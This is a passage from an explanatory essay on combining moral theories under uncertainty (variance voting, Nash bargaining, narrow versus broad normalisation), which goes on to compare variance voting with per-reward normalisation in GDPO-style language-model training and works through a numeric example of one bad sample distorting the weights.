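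The weakness is related to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. As Ecoffet and Lehman apply it, a deterministic voting system can't meet all three of these conditions: no single theory always decides, the agent never chooses an action when every theory prefers the same alternative, and adding an action never makes the agent switch from one existing action to another. Variance voting violates the third. Nash voting was unaffected by doomsday in the experiment, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that it violates the second.

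A weighted sum on a fixed common scale would meet all of these conditions, so the difficulty comes from deriving the scale from the available options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives a corresponding result for normalisation methods, and adds that none of them is immune to lying unless one theory dictates the outcome. In the doomsday example, if utilitarianism's score for doomsday were misreported as −10 instead of −300, the standard deviation of its scores would fall to 3.7 and the agent would switch. Understating how bad the worst option is would therefore give utilitarianism more influence over the choice between the other two.

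### One decision at a time or all together

Another problem is that normalising within a single two-option decision always gives a theory's preferred option +1 and the other −1. The theory with more credence then wins whether X is 2 or 10, as it did under Nash voting. Variance voting was sensitive to stakes in the gridworlds only because it averaged the variance over many states.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls normalising within each decision "narrow" and normalising across all decisions a person might face "broad", and recommends the broad version. One reason is that narrow methods can't treat a decision as more important under one theory than under another. Narrow methods can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Newberry and Ord raise the standard example of such a cycle as an objection to their own parliament. The first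 of three equally probable theories ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, so each option loses to another by two votes to one.

The result of bargaining also depends on whether decisions are taken separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. She is evenly split between two theories. On the first, donating to reduce extinction risk matters most, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. On the second, not killing matters most, and the local donation is slightly better. If she takes the decisions separately, Nash bargaining has her toss a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, she can compromise by letting two die and donating to reduce extinction risk,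 which follows each theory on the issue that matters most to it. With the numbers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign, the coin tosses have an average value of 0 on each theory, and the compromise has a value of 9 on each.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because nobody can consider every decision at once and the answer should not depend on how someone groups them. Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament and settle for using common sense to decide when to convene it. A reinforcement learning agent can do somewhat better, because its estimates already cover later steps. Nash voting improved when two dilemmas shared a budget, which was a small version of Jenny's compromise.

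But a reinforcement learning agent's policy also determines which states it visits. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which two theories prefer different first moves and variance voting never settles on either. Whichever move the agent makes leads to states that lower the variance of the theory that opposed it, which gives that theory enough influence to reverse the move. They suggest that randomising between the two moves could be stable, but they did not test this.

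Bargaining also introduces an aversion to moral risk, a drawback that summing expected values avoids. Suppose one act has an expected value of 1.5 under each of two equally likely theories, while another is worth 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second. The averages are equal if the units are comparable, but the Nash product is higher for the first act when the disagreement point is zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that this aversion is undesirable, partly because it treats a suitable lottery as equivalent to a real compromise. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a different version of internal bargaining, in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources proportional to its credence. This is easier to picture for a charitable budget than for an agent at a railway switch, which can't divide its one action between theories.

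### The same formula in language-model training

Variance voting has nearly the same form as GDPO, in which Liu and colleagues normalise each reward within a group of responses before adding the weighted results. Rewards correspond to theories, weights to credences, and the sampled responses to a prompt to the available actions. Ecoffet and Lehman normalise to stop a theory's arbitrary scale from determining its influence, whereas Liu and colleagues normalise to stop different combinations of rewards from producing the same advantage.

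Variance voting picks the option with the highest score, while Liu and colleagues' method makes every response with a positive total more likely and every response with a negative total less likely. Their method is also narrow in the philosophers' sense, because it normalises each reward by its spread across only the responses the policy happens to produce for a given prompt.

One very bad sample can therefore have the same effect as doomsday. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and conciseness a weight of 0.4. The policy writes two detailed answers, which each score 3 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, and two brief answers, which each score 1 for helpfulness and 2 for conciseness. After normalisation, each detailed answer has a weighted total of 0.2 and each brief one has −0.2, so training favours detail.

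Now add a fifth response, a piece of nonsense that scores −38 for helpfulness and 1.5 for conciseness.

| Response | Total without the nonsense | Total with the nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Brief answers | −0.20 | 0.71 |
| Nonsense | | −1.20 |

Training rightly discourages the nonsense, but it now also discourages the detailed answers and favours the brief ones. The four good answers have the same helpfulness scores as before, but the difference between them is now tiny compared with the new standard deviation of 16. The standard deviation for conciseness has barely changed.

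If the developer added the weighted rewards before normalising, as in ordinary GRPO, the nonsense would shrink all the differences by the same factor and the detailed answers would stay ahead. This order avoids the doomsday problem, but each reward's influence still depends on its original scale.

A lower limit on the helpfulness score would reduce the distortion. With a floor of 0, the detailed answers would again have the higher total, 0.25 to 0.15. Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 already have such a limit, so the problem is likely to be worst for reward models with unbounded scores. But the floor is another choice of scale, and it increases the helpfulness score's influence over the remaining options, as understating the badness of doomsday did for utilitarianism.
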